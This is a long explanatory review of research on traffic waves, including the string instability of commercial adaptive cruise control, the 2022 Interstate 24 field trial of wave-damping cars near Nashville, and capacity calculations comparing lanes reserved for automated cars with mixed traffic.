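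The researchers told the other drivers to drive as if in rush hour and to "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead" if a gap opened. This was meant to keep them from smoothing out the wave themselves, so that any improvement would come from the one controlled car. The instructions make the cause clear, but they probably also made the waves stronger than they would have been with drivers free to hang back. In Nagoya, cautious drivers prevented waves entirely. The 42.5 per cent fuel saving is relative to drivers told to close gaps, and drivers who already leave more room have less to gain.

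The ring also had only one lane, so drivers could not cut in, and Stern and colleagues call for experiments with several lanes. They note that the gap in Experiment A did not stay large once the wave had gone. Waves on real roads are also messier than the one on the ring. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2024) examined 47 hours of traffic on a 6.75-kilometre stretch of American motorway and found that waves commonly merged and split.

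### Adaptive cruise control in ordinary cars

Stern and colleagues suggested that the adaptive cruise control in some new cars could in principle do the same, because their control rules needed little more than the car's speed, the gap ahead and an estimate of the average speed of traffic. Tests of cars on sale showed that manufacturers had not designed them to do this.

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles of driving. In most of the tests, a car using adaptive cruise control followed a lead car that drove a set pattern of speeds. The researchers then fitted a car-following model to the recordings. All seven systems were string unstable at both the shortest and longest gap settings.

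They also tested the fitted model against a line of eight real cars. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 miles an hour (80 to 71 kilometres an hour), and seven identical saloons followed with their systems on the shortest setting. Each slowed more than the one ahead. By the end of the line, the slowdown had grown from 6 miles an hour to 25, an average increase of about 23% per follower. The model had predicted 21 miles an hour. The last car dropped below its system's minimum operating speed, so its driver had to take over in the middle of the slowdown.

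This model fell far short of the string-stability condition in the section on theory. Its b + 2c was about 0.7, but its short gap required about 2.4. Longer gap settings slowed the growth for most models, but not all. Manufacturers' choices evidently make a large difference. In simulated lines of cars, one model at its shortest setting failed in any line longer than four vehicles, while the hybrid worked in lines of 15.

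Other tests found the same problem. In their earlier study of a luxury electric car, Gunter and colleagues cite unstable results from three cars in 2003 and from a line of cars in 2014. In *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021) studied a line of 11 cars, ten of them with commercial systems. According to a later review by Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, these cars amplified disturbances, more on slopes, and the researchers attributed the instability to the manufacturers' software rather than to adaptive cruise control itself.

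Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022), in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity*, found that a system that monitors two vehicles ahead instead of one can be string stable in a wide range of conditions. Radar can track both vehicles without any communication between cars. Such a system would detect a slowdown before the car directly ahead had reacted to it.

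The eight-car test is evidence against both separating and mixing. Adaptive cruise control cars of this kind would add to the waves in ordinary traffic. In a lane reserved for them, much as in the test, a small slowdown would grow from car to car, with no human drivers in between to damp it.

### Whether human drivers would do better

As in their earlier study, Gunter and colleagues did not compare the systems with human drivers, who may amplify disturbances even more. Motoring Research's *Adaptive cruise control could kill the phantom traffic jam* reports a test in which Ford and Vanderbilt University had people drive on a closed course with and without adaptive cruise control. They concluded that the technology could reduce jams that have no visible cause. Ford sells such systems. Also, a good result for one system would not carry over to models that behave as differently as the seven above.

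Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*. In their experiment in Hefei, China, 25 people drove in a line behind a leader who averaged about 39 kilometres an hour in the run they present. Small disturbances faded and no wave formed. The researchers think this is because people leave disproportionately more room above a certain speed, so they can use up some of the gap before they have to brake. In data from 22 commercial systems, gaps grew only in proportion to speed.

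However, only the human drivers in this comparison were tested on a road. The 25 cars with adaptive cruise control were simulated using values that Gunter and colleagues had fitted to a real system. Six bands of slow traffic formed in that simulation, and the estimate that automation multiplied fuel use by 2.7 to 5.0 also comes from simulations. The human result is also hard to generalise, because human drivers in other lines, and on the rings in Japan and Arizona, did amplify disturbances. These experiments differed in speed, spacing and instructions, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

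Newer cars could also behave differently. In *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control*, Shang and Wang (2026) still describe commercial systems as string unstable and as leaving longer time gaps than people do, but the field tests they cite date from 2020 to 2022. They attribute these problems partly to a setting that such tests seldom examine, the distance at which a car stops holding its set speed and starts following the car ahead. In their simulations, shortening this distance raised throughput by up to 58.6 per cent and cut speed variation by up to 39.7 per cent, with no change to the car-following rule.

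Electric cars are another possible exception. Lapardhaja, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential Congestion Relief from Electric Vehicles (EVs)*, point out that electric motors deliver force immediately and can brake the car gently with little delay. Adaptive cruise control in an electric car could therefore keep a shorter gap and accelerate faster when leaving a jam. Shang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, also suggest that the known drawbacks of adaptive cruise control may not apply to electric cars. But an electric motor alone is not enough, because the 2015 luxury car that Gunter and colleagues found to be string unstable was electric.

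### Mixing several automated cars with human drivers

*Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested shares of automated cars between those in the ring, which had one automated car, and the eight-car line, which had no human followers. On a straight 1.5-kilometre track, the researchers spread six automated cars, whose following rule they could set, among human drivers in lines of 7, 10, 13 and 20 cars. The leader held a constant 20 or 30 kilometres an hour, so every disturbance came from the followers. For comparison, people also drove the six cars in the three longer lines. The researchers asked all human drivers to follow closely whenever it was safe.

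The automated cars kept a time gap of 1.5 seconds plus a fixed distance. Their effect depended strongly on their share, which the table gives without counting the leader:

| Cars in the line | Automated share | Growth of speed swings along the line, compared with all-human driving | Extra length of the line at 20 km/h | Extra length at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | Much slower | 30% | 27% |
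| 13 | 50% | No significant difference | 25% | 30% |
| 20 | 32% | No significant difference | 15% | 20% |

In the ten-car line, average speed fluctuated less than a third as much as with people driving every car. With half of the followers automated, this benefit almost vanished. In one better result for the 20-car line, average speed at 30 kilometres an hour fluctuated about half as much as in the all-human runs. But there were only two of those runs at that speed, and the swings still grew from car to car at a similar rate.

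A share of 50 per cent achieved less than the single car in Arizona, mostly because the cars used different car-following rules. FollowerStopper is designed to keep a steady speed and let the gap vary. The six Chinese cars were set to keep a particular gap, so they had to copy much of what the car ahead did. Their settings also fall slightly short of the string-stability condition, since b + 2c is 1.05 and needs to be 1.33. This is consistent with the result from the seven-car line, where the speed swings still grew slightly even though all the followers were automated. Cars like these amplify disturbances less than the human drivers they replace, but they cannot cancel out the amplification from the remaining human drivers.

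They also took up more room. At the same speed, a line that is 30 per cent longer carries nearly a quarter fewer cars past a given point each hour. Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and throughput, in which a larger automated share made traffic steadier but generally reduced the flow. The seven-car line, in effect a short reserved lane, was the smoothest of the four but had the lowest flow, because the automated cars left more space than human drivers who were trying to stay close. Reserving a lane for such cars would make its traffic steadier but waste some of its capacity.

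However, the trade-off results from the cars' settings. In simulations of the 20-car line, Zheng and colleagues made the automated cars respond more than three times as strongly to speed differences. This made the line more stable and shortened it slightly, from 252 metres to 247. Lengthening the time gap from 1.4 to 2.6 seconds also improved stability, but stretched the line from 251 metres to 282. A manufacturer can therefore make traffic steadier without leaving a bigger gap. The researchers planned to test this on the track.

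### Following a car known to be automated

All these experiments could give misleading results if people drive differently behind an automated car. Stern and colleagues tried to rule this out. They told drivers that the special car would switch between human and automatic control, and asked them to concentrate on their own driving and not guess which was in use. The car also ran half a vehicle's width further out than the others, to leave room for an emergency manoeuvre, and they told the driver behind it to treat it as being in the same lane. The results therefore show how a controlled car affects traffic when the people around it try to ignore that it is special.

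Two small field experiments, summarised in a review by Zheng and colleagues, examined how human drivers respond to automated cars. Rahmati and colleagues (2019) studied the last driver in a line of three cars. The lead car followed a set pattern of speeds, and the middle car was sometimes automated and sometimes driven by a person. The last driver followed the two kinds of car in measurably different ways, and following the automated one was more comfortable. Part of this could be a response to smoother driving, which would have the same effect if a person were in control.

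Zhao and colleagues (2020) tested more directly how knowing that a car is automated affects the driver behind it. They had people follow an automated car that drove at either constant or changing speeds. People's responses depended on how much they trusted automated cars, not on how the car ahead drove. If this holds more widely, the same automated car could affect traffic differently depending on who is behind it. A driver who trusts it may follow closely, while a wary one may leave a gap that absorbs stop-and-go waves. Markings that identify a car as automated would then influence traffic even if its software stayed the same, and that influence could change as people gained experience. Short track tests can detect immediate reactions, but lasting behavioural adaptation may take months of sharing a road to appear.

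## The open-highway trial on Interstate 24

From 14 to 18 November 2022, the CIRCLES Consortium, a group of universities working with carmakers, tested wave-damping cars in the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The trial, known as the MegaVanderTest, included lane changes and ordinary commuters, which the track experiments had lacked. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls it the largest field test of automated vehicles aimed at smoothing traffic.

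*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of 100 ordinary cars with modified adaptive cruise control, 97 of them Nissan Rogues. The system controlled only speed, so a person steered every car. The researchers hired more than 150 drivers, including security guards and delivery drivers, and gave each a route and a lane. Drivers were to switch on the controller whenever they were in that lane. The researchers first planned a single loop, but they expected the test cars to cause a queue at one exit that could spill back onto the highway, so they split the fleet between two overlapping routes.

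The trial coincided with the opening of I-24 MOTION, a 6.8-kilometre section of the road with 276 cameras on poles 34 to 41 metres high. Software reconstructs the path of every vehicle from the video, so the researchers could study both the test cars and the commuters around them.

### Choosing a speed from a server

In the first ring-road experiment, a researcher chose the controlled car's speed by watching the traffic. In Nashville, a program on a server proposed a speed for each part of the road, as Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*. INRIX, a traffic-data company, supplied average speeds for stretches of road about 800 metres long. The figures arrived every minute but were about three minutes old, long enough for a wave moving backwards at 20 kilometres an hour, as on the Nagoya ring, to travel a kilometre.

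To make up for the delay, a neural network trained on nearly three years of morning traffic predicted current traffic from the previous six minutes of data. The program combined this prediction with the speeds that the test cars reported every second to estimate the speed in each lane. It then averaged these estimates over the road ahead, so that a car received a lower target speed before it reached slow traffic. If the program detected a fixed bottleneck, it also created a buffer zone upstream, where cars slowed early and arrived less tightly packed.

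Wang and colleagues describe the result as a variable speed limit that cars carry with them. Roadside signs stay in one place, cost a lot to install and depend on drivers obeying them, but a driver behind a slower car has to slow down or change lanes. This only works if the automated cars share lanes with other drivers.

Each test car computed its own response to its target. The researchers could not send acceleration commands to the Nissans, so they built a circuit that imitated presses of the cruise-control buttons on the steering wheel. It could raise or lower the set speed and set the time gap to roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. The car's original cruise control still followed the vehicle ahead and kept its safety functions.

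The added controller received the car's own speed, the server's target, the current cruise-control settings and a signal showing whether a vehicle was within about 80 metres ahead. It did not receive that vehicle's distance or speed. As a safeguard, the set speed had to stay between 15 miles an hour below and 5 above the car's recent average, and between 20 and 73 miles an hour overall. The Nissans' speed control was therefore much cruder than that of the car on the Arizona ring, which adjusted its speed to the exact gap.

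### Training on recorded traffic

The researchers trained the Nissans' controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn a higher score. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) describes this work from the first simulations to the motorway. The training data came from an instrumented car that people had driven on I-24 before the trial. The researchers mainly used 60 westbound drives, totalling 772 kilometres and 8.8 hours.

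In each simulation, the first car replayed one of these drives. The controlled car followed it, with a line of simulated human drivers behind whose settings made them amplify waves. The controller lost points for strong acceleration, high fuel use, departures from the server's target, and a gap that was too small or too large.

Rahmani and colleagues warn that replayed drivers cannot react to an automated car. This limitation matters less here than in most simulations because the replayed car was in front, and drivers respond mainly to what is ahead of them. The simulated drivers behind could react, but only as their equation specified. Before the trial, the researchers compared 12 car controllers and two versions of the server program in simulated waves, bottlenecks and free-flowing traffic, and chose a reinforcement-learning controller for the Nissans.

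Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a related controller that set acceleration directly and measured the gap to the vehicle ahead. They simulated 200 vehicles, 4 per cent of them automated, behind each of six recorded drives not used in training. The combined fuel economy of all the vehicles rose by 4 to 20 per cent, and it rose most on the drive with the most waves.

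Lane changes reduced the largest gains. When the simulation let other drivers cut in front of the automated cars, the gain on the drive with the most waves fell from 20 to 15 per cent, and a 15 per cent gain corresponds to using about 13 per cent less fuel. On another drive the gain fell from 17 to 8 per cent. Throughput was higher when people filled the gaps, but on the drive with the most waves it was still 5 per cent lower than with human drivers alone. The server's information was useful but not essential, since the gain on that drive without it, and with no lane changes, was 17 per cent instead of 20.

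Wang and colleagues simulated the server program at a single-lane bottleneck, also with 4 per cent of the cars automated. Throughput rose by 5 per cent and the spread of speeds fell by 34 per cent, while average speed fell by 2 per cent. They report a 34 per cent cut in fuel use, but their totals of 163.57 and 137.73 gallons give a cut of 16 per cent.

### One car in one wave

The clearest field result comes from a Toyota RAV4. Hayat and colleagues gave it an equation-based controller that set the car's acceleration directly, without reinforcement learning or imitated button presses. The controller calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. One kept the car from exceeding a safe speed, one moved it towards a target speed, and one anticipated braking by the car ahead.

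The safe speed is the highest from which the car could still stop if the car ahead braked as hard as possible:

safe speed = √(2A × (gap − s + (speed of car ahead)² ÷ 2B))

Here A and B are the maximum braking rates of the controlled car and the car ahead, and s is a reserve distance. As an illustration, suppose both cars can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared, the gap is 30 metres and the reserve is 5 metres. If the car ahead is travelling at 10 metres per second, the controlled car may travel at up to 20 metres per second. The safety rule therefore lets the controlled car hold a steady speed while the car ahead speeds up and slows down, as long as the gap is large enough.

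The controller took its target speed from the server when server data was available. Otherwise, it used the average speed of the car ahead over roughly the length of one wave, and added some speed to catch up if the gap became too large. This method resembles the controller in the third Arizona experiment. The anticipation rule set the gentlest braking that would still avoid a collision if the car ahead kept slowing at its current rate until it stopped.

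The test took place on Wednesday 16 November between 8.10 and 8.50 a.m., on a 9.33-kilometre stretch with four westbound lanes. The car travelled in the third lane from the left. The controller could only start above 20 miles an hour and switched off after some close cut-ins or strong braking, so automation was intermittent. When traffic was too slow to switch it back on, the driver followed its speed commands manually, with help from a researcher in the passenger seat.

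Hayat and colleagues analysed the car's passage through one wave, comparing vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead of the car with vehicles up to 400 metres behind it. The variance of speed was 19.6 square metres per second squared ahead and 9.4 behind, or 52 per cent lower. In part of the wave, the car held a nearly steady speed while traffic in front repeatedly sped up and slowed down. It eventually caught up with the slowest section and had to slow too. Even there, the variance was lower behind the car, at 1.08 compared with 1.73 ahead.

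The size of the effect depends on which vehicles the comparison includes:

| Vehicles behind, up to | Compared with up to 1,400 m ahead | Compared with up to 600 m ahead | Compared with up to 200 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% | −67% | −74% |
| 400 m | −52% | −62% | −70% |
| 600 m | −52% | −62% | −69% |
| 800 m | −41% | −53% | −63% |
| 1,000 m | −22% | −39% | −51% |
| 1,200 m | −11% | −30% | −44% |
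| 1,400 m | +5% | −17% | −34% |

The researchers write in their introduction that variance was 50 per cent lower over 1.4 kilometres behind the car, but in their conclusion they give the distance as 600 metres. The table supports the shorter distance. Oscillations reappeared beyond about 600 metres, and variance over the full 1.4 kilometres was slightly higher than ahead of the car. That figure includes the smoother traffic close to the car, so it probably understates how unsteady the more distant vehicles were.

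This pattern fits the theory that human drivers gradually rebuild a disturbance after an automated car has damped it. If each vehicle in the wave took up about 20 metres of road, 600 metres would hold 30 vehicles, which is in the middle of the range of 20 to 40 per automated car that Cui and colleagues estimated from simulations. The agreement is only rough, since the spacing is assumed and the distance comes from one wave.

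Hayat and colleagues consider the effect similar to the one on the ring, but over about twice the distance. It was smaller, however. The 52 per cent fall in the variance of speeds is a 31 per cent fall in standard deviation, the measure Stern and colleagues used on the ring. There, standard deviation fell by 55 per cent with the Arizona controller that had no outside information and by 81 per cent with FollowerStopper. A smaller effect is unsurprising on a motorway, where new disturbances keep arriving and nobody had told the commuters how to drive.

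### Other explanations for the smoother traffic

The vehicles ahead of the RAV4 were not a randomly chosen comparison group, and motorway waves often merge and split, so this one might have weakened even without the controlled car. To check, the researchers looked at the same wave in the leftmost lane, which had no automated car at that point, and found that its oscillations continued throughout. They avoided the neighbouring lane because the car might have affected it too.

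The comparison between lanes makes it less likely that the wave weakened on its own, but it covers only one pair of lanes in one wave, and lanes can carry different mixes of cars and trucks. It also relies on diagrams of the vehicles' paths, without a matching calculation of variance. Other test cars were on the road that morning and could have affected the traffic ahead or behind.

Lane changes create a further problem. The same drivers stayed behind the controlled car throughout the ring experiment, but on I-24 a driver who found it too slow could overtake, leaving the more patient drivers behind it. Others could move into the gap ahead of it. For cars under direct acceleration control, the researchers had added a rule that softened unnecessary braking after a cut-in. In one recorded case, another vehicle cut in 65 metres ahead, and the rule smoothed the response for 2.9 seconds. This may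 avoid a new disturbance, but it does not restore the lost space.

Even with these doubts, the result extends the ring experiments to a busy four-lane road, where the steady speed was unknown and other drivers could change lanes. Traffic was much steadier for a stretch behind a controlled car, although the result does not show that the people in that stretch arrived sooner.

### How many of the cars were automated

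Hayat and colleagues expected automated cars to make up 1 to 3 per cent of traffic, whereas Vanderbilt University's project page, *CIRCLES*, gives about 5 per cent without explaining how it was counted. Both figures could be right, because the share depends on which lanes are counted. As an illustration, suppose each of the 100 cars passes a given camera once every 40 minutes, so that the camera records 150 passes an hour. If the four lanes carry 6,000 vehicles an hour, the test cars make up 2.5 per cent of traffic. If they keep to two lanes that carry half the traffic, they make up 5 per cent of the vehicles in those lanes.

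A car with its controller switched off should not count towards the share either. Lee and colleagues found that controllers were active 38 per cent of the time on Wednesday and 78 per cent on Thursday. Counting only active cars would reduce the example's overall share of 2.5 per cent to about 1 per cent on Wednesday and 2 per cent on Thursday, both below the 2.5 to 5 per cent that Cui and colleagues thought necessary in practice.

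Given the RAV4's 600-metre range, covering all four westbound lanes of the 14.5-kilometre test stretch would take about 97 cars, one every 600 metres in each lane. The fleet had about a hundred, but their drivers also had to leave the motorway, drive back and take breaks. The fleet therefore could not have covered the whole stretch continuously, even if all its controllers had been as effective as the RAV4's.

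### Results for the whole fleet

The five days differed in ways that make them hard to compare. The table combines Wang and colleagues' record of the Nissans with the activity rates that Lee and colleagues report:

| Day | Nissans on the road | Conditions | Controllers active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | More than 80 | Ordinary adaptive cruise control, no server targets | None |
| Tuesday | None | Bad weather | None |
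| Wednesday | More than 80 | Server targets westbound only | 38% of the time |
| Thursday | More than 80 | Server targets, with long delays at the server | 78% of the time |
| Friday | 97 | Server targets | Not stated |

Wang and colleagues treat Monday as the baseline for human driving, but the Nissans were using ordinary adaptive cruise control then. The systems that Gunter and colleagues tested were string unstable, so the Nissans may have made Monday's traffic less smooth. The accounts of Thursday are hard to reconcile. Lee and colleagues attribute the higher activity rate partly to more reliable communication with the cars, while Wang and colleagues observed high server delays that day.

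Lee and colleagues estimated the fuel use of every vehicle on the instrumented section by applying vehicle energy models to the paths that the cameras recorded. Their maps show traffic waves on the motorway on Wednesday and Thursday, with higher fuel use inside the waves. The researchers had not expected such a small share of automated cars to remove every wave, and they write that the cars "may still have had some positive contribution" to energy efficiency.

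They support this with specific episodes. At about 7 a.m. on Wednesday, two cars with active controllers noticeably damped a wave, which then grew as four cars with inactive controllers drove through it. At about 8:25 a.m., an area of high fuel use coincided with a group of test cars whose controllers were all inactive. Thursday's map showed no similar groups of inactive cars and no area of high fuel use as large.

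Inactive controllers could have been a result of bad traffic as well as a cause. Wang and colleagues found that drivers tended to take over when restarting from a complete stop, which happens most often in heavy congestion. A jam would therefore produce both high fuel use and inactive controllers, even if the controllers had no effect. The area of high fuel use at 8.25 also included a climb, which raises fuel use, although Thursday's traffic climbed the same hill.

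Evidence that the fleet improved traffic flow is weaker still. Wang and colleagues note that congestion often began before the test cars arrived, which left little room for improvement. A project page with the same title as their paper, *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, reports that traffic density fell by 8 per cent overall and by 52 per cent while congestion was forming at bottlenecks, but does not name the baseline or the method. Fewer cars per kilometre can result from faster traffic, but also from fewer people travelling or from the automated cars leaving larger gaps.

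In the month of the trial, Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) quoted the mathematician Benjamin Seibold, one of the project's leaders, as saying that the cars "will not eliminate congestion" but would significantly reduce fuel use for every vehicle on the road. Vanderbilt University later said the trial had demonstrated lower fuel use but gave no figure. The savings of more than 15 per cent that Lichtlé and colleagues report come from simulation, not from the I-24 trial.

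A stronger test would switch the controllers on and off in randomly chosen periods while keeping the same cars on the road. Differences in demand and weather would then tend to even out, if the periods were long enough for earlier traffic waves to clear. The analysis would have to compare periods by their assigned setting, even if some drivers ignored it, because traffic affects whether drivers follow the assignment. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* (2025) presents the trial as a road map for other large experiments in live traffic, and a randomised schedule would be a useful addition.

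### Whether drivers used the system

Wave damping in the trial also depended on when drivers used the controller. Wang and colleagues found that on Friday one driver never activated it, another used it in congestion but not in free-flowing traffic, and a third used it only in free-flowing traffic. The third driver's car could do little to damp waves, because its controller was off when they occurred. These drivers had been trained and paid to use the system, so ordinary owners might use it less.

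The cars' speed settings matched the server's targets and the speed of surrounding traffic about equally well, with correlations of 0.560 and 0.566. Wang and colleagues suggest that the controllers may have prioritized fitting in with nearby vehicles, but the similarity is hard to interpret because the server calculated its targets from traffic speeds. They also note that the best speed for traffic as a whole can be much lower than the speed of cars in the next lane, and that a driver who is being overtaken may feel out of step and trust the system less. Most of the benefit goes to people further back, who may not know that a car ahead is helping them.

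## Calculations and simulations of reserved lanes and shared roads

The wave-damping cars on I-24 shared their lanes with other traffic, so the trial could not show how a reserved lane would have affected traffic flow. Few reserved lanes exist, and researchers compare reserved and shared lanes mostly by calculation and simulation. The simplest comparison is of how many cars can pass per hour under each design.

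### A two-lane road

Suppose a motorway has two lanes in each direction. Automated cars that follow another automated car keep a time headway of 0.9 seconds, and all other cars keep 1.8 seconds. A lane of human drivers then carries 2,000 cars an hour, and a lane of automated cars carries 4,000.

If the two kinds of car mix in random order and a share p is automated, the chance that a car and the one ahead of it are both automated is p². Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, in *Capacity Modeling and Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, derived the capacity of a mixed lane in this way. Here the average headway is 1.8 − 0.9p² seconds, so the two lanes together carry

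7,200 ÷ (1.8 − 0.9p²) vehicles an hour

Because p is squared, a small share of automated cars adds little capacity. With a tenth of the cars automated, only one pair in a hundred can close up, and capacity rises by 0.5 per cent. With half automated, it rises by 14 per cent.

Under strict segregation, each type of car has one lane. If the mix of cars stays the same, total flow stops growing as soon as either lane is full. The human lane fills when total flow reaches 2,000 ÷ (1 − p), and the reserved lane fills when it reaches 4,000 ÷ p, so the road's capacity is the smaller of the two.

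The table adds two looser designs. In one, automated cars may use the general lane as well as their own. In the other, automated cars must stay in one lane, but human drivers may use both.

| Automated share | Mixed | Strict segregation | Reserved lane, optional use | Automated cars kept to one lane, people in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,020 | 2,220 | 2,220 | 4,040 |
| 20% | 4,080 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,160 |
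| 40% | 4,350 | 3,330 | 3,330 | 4,650 |
| 60% | 4,880 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,560 |
| 67% | 5,140 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 80% | 5,880 | 5,000 | 6,210 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 6,720 | 4,440 | 6,800 | 4,440 |
| 100% | 8,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |

When 20 per cent of cars are automated, strict segregation wastes most of the reserved lane, because the human lane is full with 2,000 cars while the corresponding 500 automated cars take up only an eighth of the space in theirs. Strict segregation beats mixing only when between about 59 and 73 per cent of cars are automated. It does best at two-thirds, when both lanes fill at the same time. Above that share, the reserved lane fills up while the human lane still has room.

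Optional use solves this second problem, so the reserved lane keeps its advantage above 73 per cent. Optional use makes no difference below two-thirds, because the general lane is then the full one.

The last column shows that at low shares of automated cars, closing a lane to them is better than closing one to people. Human drivers lose no space, and the automated cars, all in one lane, follow one another more often. The gain is only 2 per cent at a 20 per cent share but 7 per cent at 40. The closure also leaves one lane without automated cars to damp its traffic waves.

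On wider roads, a reserved lane increases capacity at lower shares of automated cars because it takes up a smaller part of the road. With the same headways, strict segregation with one reserved lane carries more cars than mixing when 38 to 56 per cent of cars are automated on a three-lane road, and when 28 to 45 per cent are on a four-lane road. If only a tenth of cars were automated, reserving one of three lanes would cut the road's capacity from about 6,030 cars an hour to 4,440.

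### Following a human driver closely

In this calculation, a reserved lane helps only because automated cars cannot follow human drivers closely. Lazar and colleagues also considered cars whose sensors let them follow any vehicle at the short headway. The average headway is then 1.8 − 0.9p seconds, whatever the order of the cars. Mixed lanes carry 4,440 cars an hour when 20 per cent of cars are automated and 6,000 when two-thirds are. Strict segregation matches mixing when two-thirds are automated but carries fewer cars at every other share.

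Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling traffic capacity in the mixed HV and CAV environment*, derived a more general test that allows a different headway for each kind of pair. If platoon length is unlimited, grouping cars by type raises capacity only when the headways of the two unlike pairs (a human behind an automated car, and the reverse) add up to more than those of the two like pairs. In the example above, the unlike pairs total 3.6 seconds and the like pairs 2.7. If automated cars instead follow every car at 0.9 seconds, both totals are 2.7 and the order of the cars does not affect capacity.

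Automated cars could also get the benefit of short headways by grouping together in ordinary traffic, without closing a lane to anyone. If half the cars on the two-lane road are automated and they alternate with human drivers, the road carries 4,000 cars an hour. It carries 4,570 if the order is random and 5,330 if the automated cars form a single long platoon in each lane. Strict segregation carries only 4,000 at the same share.

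Li and colleagues also include a maximum platoon length. If platoons are limited to four cars, with 1.8 seconds between platoons, the reserved lane in the example carries 3,200 cars an hour instead of 4,000.

Shorter headways within a platoon raise the share of automated cars at which a reserved lane becomes worthwhile. With headways of 0.6 seconds instead of 0.9, the lane could carry 6,000 cars an hour, but it needs more automated cars to fill it. Strict segregation then beats mixing only when between 63 and 82 per cent of cars are automated.

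Automated cars might also leave longer gaps than people do, as the six on the Chinese test track did. In *A mixed traffic capacity analysis and lane management model*, Ghiasi, Hussain and colleagues (2017) calculated the conditions under which a rising share of automated cars reduces road capacity, and warned against assuming that automation increases it.

Human drivers may respond to automated cars in ways that make mixing reduce capacity, which never happens in the simple formula. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) models drivers who will move into a gap of 12 metres in front of an automated car, because it gives way, but want 23 metres in front of a human driver. With half the cars automated, capacity falls from about 1,400 vehicles an hour to 1,300, and it exceeds the all-human level only when more than 85 per cent are automated. A reserved lane would prevent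 many of these cut-ins, but programming the cars to give way less readily might also do so.

Calculations that assume fixed headways also leave out the effect of speed. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* based its simulated drivers on recorded trajectories and found that a higher share of automated cars reduced flow at low speeds and increased it at medium and high speeds. The same mix of cars could therefore increase flow on a free-flowing motorway and reduce it in a jam.

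### Models of the lanes themselves

Chen, Ahn and colleagues (2017), in *Towards vehicle automation*, calculated capacity for lanes reserved for automated cars, lanes reserved for human drivers and shared lanes, taking account of platoon size and spacing. They found that strict segregation lowers capacity, and that automated cars should go in the lanes where they are used most efficiently. As the two-lane example shows, strict segregation suits only one mix of traffic. With any other mix, one lane is short of room while the other has space.

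Ghiasi and colleagues used their capacity model to choose the best number of reserved lanes. The best number is zero if the road is not full, or if automated cars keep longer headways than the rest of the traffic. Otherwise, it rises with the number of automated cars.

*Investigating the Effects of Reserved Lanes for Autonomous Vehicles* (Talebpour, Mahmassani and Elfar, 2017) simulated individual cars on a hypothetical two-lane road with a slip road and on a four-lane highway in Chicago. It compared three rules: automated cars had to use the reserved lane, could choose whether to use it, or could drive themselves only while in it. Congestion fell and travel times became more reliable when automated cars could choose whether to use the lane and could drive themselves anywhere. A reserved lane could raise throughput when more than 50 per cent of cars were automated on the two-lane road, or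 30 per cent on the four-lane one. The simple formula gives 59 and 28 per cent, which is fairly close for a calculation that ignores lane changes and slip roads.

*A Queueing Model and Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles on Highways*, a chapter of Mirzaeian's dissertation (2022), is less favourable to reserved lanes. In this model, integrating automated cars never made traffic worse than having no automated cars. A reserved lane improved on having no automated cars only when the highway was heavily congested and most vehicles were automated. Even then, it could yield higher throughput than integration but not shorter travel times. The paper cautions against proposals to introduce reserved lanes when automated cars first become common.

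Its estimates of the gains from automation are much larger than the simple formula's. When it was calibrated to data from highly congested highways, it predicted that 22 per cent automated cars could raise throughput by 30 per cent, and full automation by more than 400 per cent. The formula gives gains of 2.5 and 100 per cent. Much of that difference must come from assumptions about gaps and platoons, so a percentage gain is hard to interpret without knowing those assumptions.

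Reserved lanes also did better in two further simulations once most cars were automated. In *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019), flow peaked at 3,400 vehicles an hour per lane when 90 per cent of cars were automated. *Analyzing the Impact of Different Lane Management Strategies on Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) compared 13 arrangements on two-lane and three-lane roads. When the share of automated cars was medium to high, reserving lanes for them improved capacity and stability, especially if the lanes were continuous.

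At low shares, the same study found that throughput improved when human drivers had relatively separate space. This agrees with the last column of the table, though for a partly different reason. In the simulation, only human drivers slow down at random, and an automated car cannot coordinate with a human driver directly ahead. Separating them keeps the random slowdowns away from the automated cars.

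### Effects on a whole city

A reserved lane also changes traffic on roads that do not have one. Ivanchev, Knoll and colleagues (2017), in *Potentials and Implications of Dedicated Highway Lanes for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated 309,000 vehicles in Singapore's morning rush hour. They reserved one lane for automated cars on every expressway, 161 kilometres of road, and let those cars use the other lanes too. Human drivers kept a headway of 1.8 seconds and automated cars 1 second. Without automation, the average journey took about 18.5 minutes.

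When few cars were automated, the reserved lane shortened automated cars' journeys by about 25 per cent and lengthened everyone else's by about 7 per cent. Human drivers left the expressways for other major roads. The lane filled up when between 40 and 50 per cent of cars were automated, and above that share it made almost no difference to travel times. The average travel time for all drivers was shorter without a reserved lane, whatever the share of automated cars.

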